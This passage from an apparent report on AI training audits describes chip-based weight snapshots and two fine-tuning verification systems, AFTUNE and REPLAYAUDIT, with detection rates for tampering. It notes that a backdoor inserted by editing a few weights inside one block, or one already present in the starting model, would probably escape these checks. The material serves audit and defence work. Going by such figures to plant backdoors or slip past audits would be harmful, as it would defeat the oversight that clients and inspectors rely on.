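A copied checkpoint contains little evidence of how the developer trained it. To verify a claim such as "we did not train this model on hacking data", the auditor needs records from the training itself.

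One way to create such records is Shavit's 2023 proposal that chips save snapshots of the weights they hold in memory. The chips have to take the snapshots at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each one. The chip's firmware hashes the part of the weights on that chip, and either stores the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer's matching training record has to include the weights that produced the hash, the data, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints. Shavit notes that the same method could record which weights a chip was using to answer users.

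Inspectors could find a large secret training run by examining relatively few chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses 4,030 of them for a secret run that lasts a year. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that it saved at least one in the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of holding evidence of the run. By Shavit's calculation, about 60 inspections over the year would give a 90% chance of finding evidence. The same chance of finding a run the size of GPT-3's would require about 24,300 inspections, because such a run needs only about ten chips for a year.

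The inspectors then have to check that the training history is real. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they would choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them and see whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. Researchers have found ways to forge histories that pass earlier versions of this check. Shavit suggests making forgery harder by having the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't know what the snapshots will contain. Shavit presents the whole scheme as a design that still has unsolved problems.

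Two systems from 2026 implement parts of this idea for fine-tuning, where a client pays a provider to train a model and wants to check the work. Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. The provider hashes each block's inputs and outputs and sends the hashes to the client as training proceeds. Later, the client picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment on the provider's side recomputes them. The client learns whether the results agree but never sees the weights. Working in blocks also avoids the memory limit, because the environment holds only part of the model at a time.

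AFTUNE made training 11% to 28% slower for a 14-billion-parameter model and 18% to 36% slower for an 8-billion-parameter model. Larger blocks slow training less but make some kinds of cheating easier to miss. AFTUNE stored 179 to 304 GB of records for every 2,048 training examples with the 14-billion-parameter model. At that rate, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples would produce about 9 to 15 TB.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends mainly on how many blocks the cheating affects. Jin and colleagues calculated these rates for the 8-billion-parameter model from a sampling formula, and did not measure them in trials:

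| What the provider does | Blocks the client checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips 25% of the training steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces the whole model at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 10%, all from blocks that take in training data | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

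The last row is the most worrying for an auditor. If the tampering fits inside one block, the chance of finding it equals the share of blocks that the client checks. Someone who inserts a backdoor by editing a few weights once would therefore have a good chance of escaping detection unless the client checks nearly every block.

The other system, *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), removes the need for numerical tolerance by requiring the provider to use calculation methods that always round the same way. An auditor with matching hardware and software can then reproduce the training exactly. The provider saves regular checkpoints and records every step, then seals the records with a hash before anyone chooses which steps to check. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched bit for bit. Unlike AFTUNE's client, the auditor sees the checkpoints and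 the training data.

Exact reproduction slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13.4% to 49.9%, depending on the length of the training texts. The consistent rounding caused nearly all of the slowdown, while hashing and recording added less than 1%.

Checking also takes considerable computation. In one trial, Xia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted false records at steps 19 and 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor program drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked and then rejected step 35. It had to repeat 34 steps to get there, because each check starts from the last saved checkpoint. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Finding a false step also took some luck. In a 200-step run, ten random checks have a 5% chance of finding the false step if there is only one, and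 a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing the checks on steps where the reported error or the size of the weight update looked unusual. They compared the time that random and targeted checks needed for a 90% chance of selecting a tampered step. When the provider had secretly quadrupled the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) at five or ten steps, targeting cut the audit time by 49% and 67%, respectively. When the provider had skipped five updates, targeting increased the time by 38%, because those steps did not look unusual. They also used their knowledge of where the tampering was to decide how many checks to make, which a real auditor could not do.

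Neither system has been tested on anything close to the full training of a frontier model, and neither can recover the history of a model whose developer kept no suitable records. Both also take the starting model as given, so they would miss a backdoor already in it. They would also miss harmful training data that the developer had honestly reported, unless the auditor examined the data.

When such records exist, they complement offline acquisition. ReplayAudit's seal includes a hash of the final weights. If this hash matches that of the acquired checkpoint, the auditor can connect the file on disk to a training history and check parts of that history. If the developer later fine-tuned, merged or converted the weights, the auditor also needs a record of each step, up to the serving copy whose hash the attested server signs.
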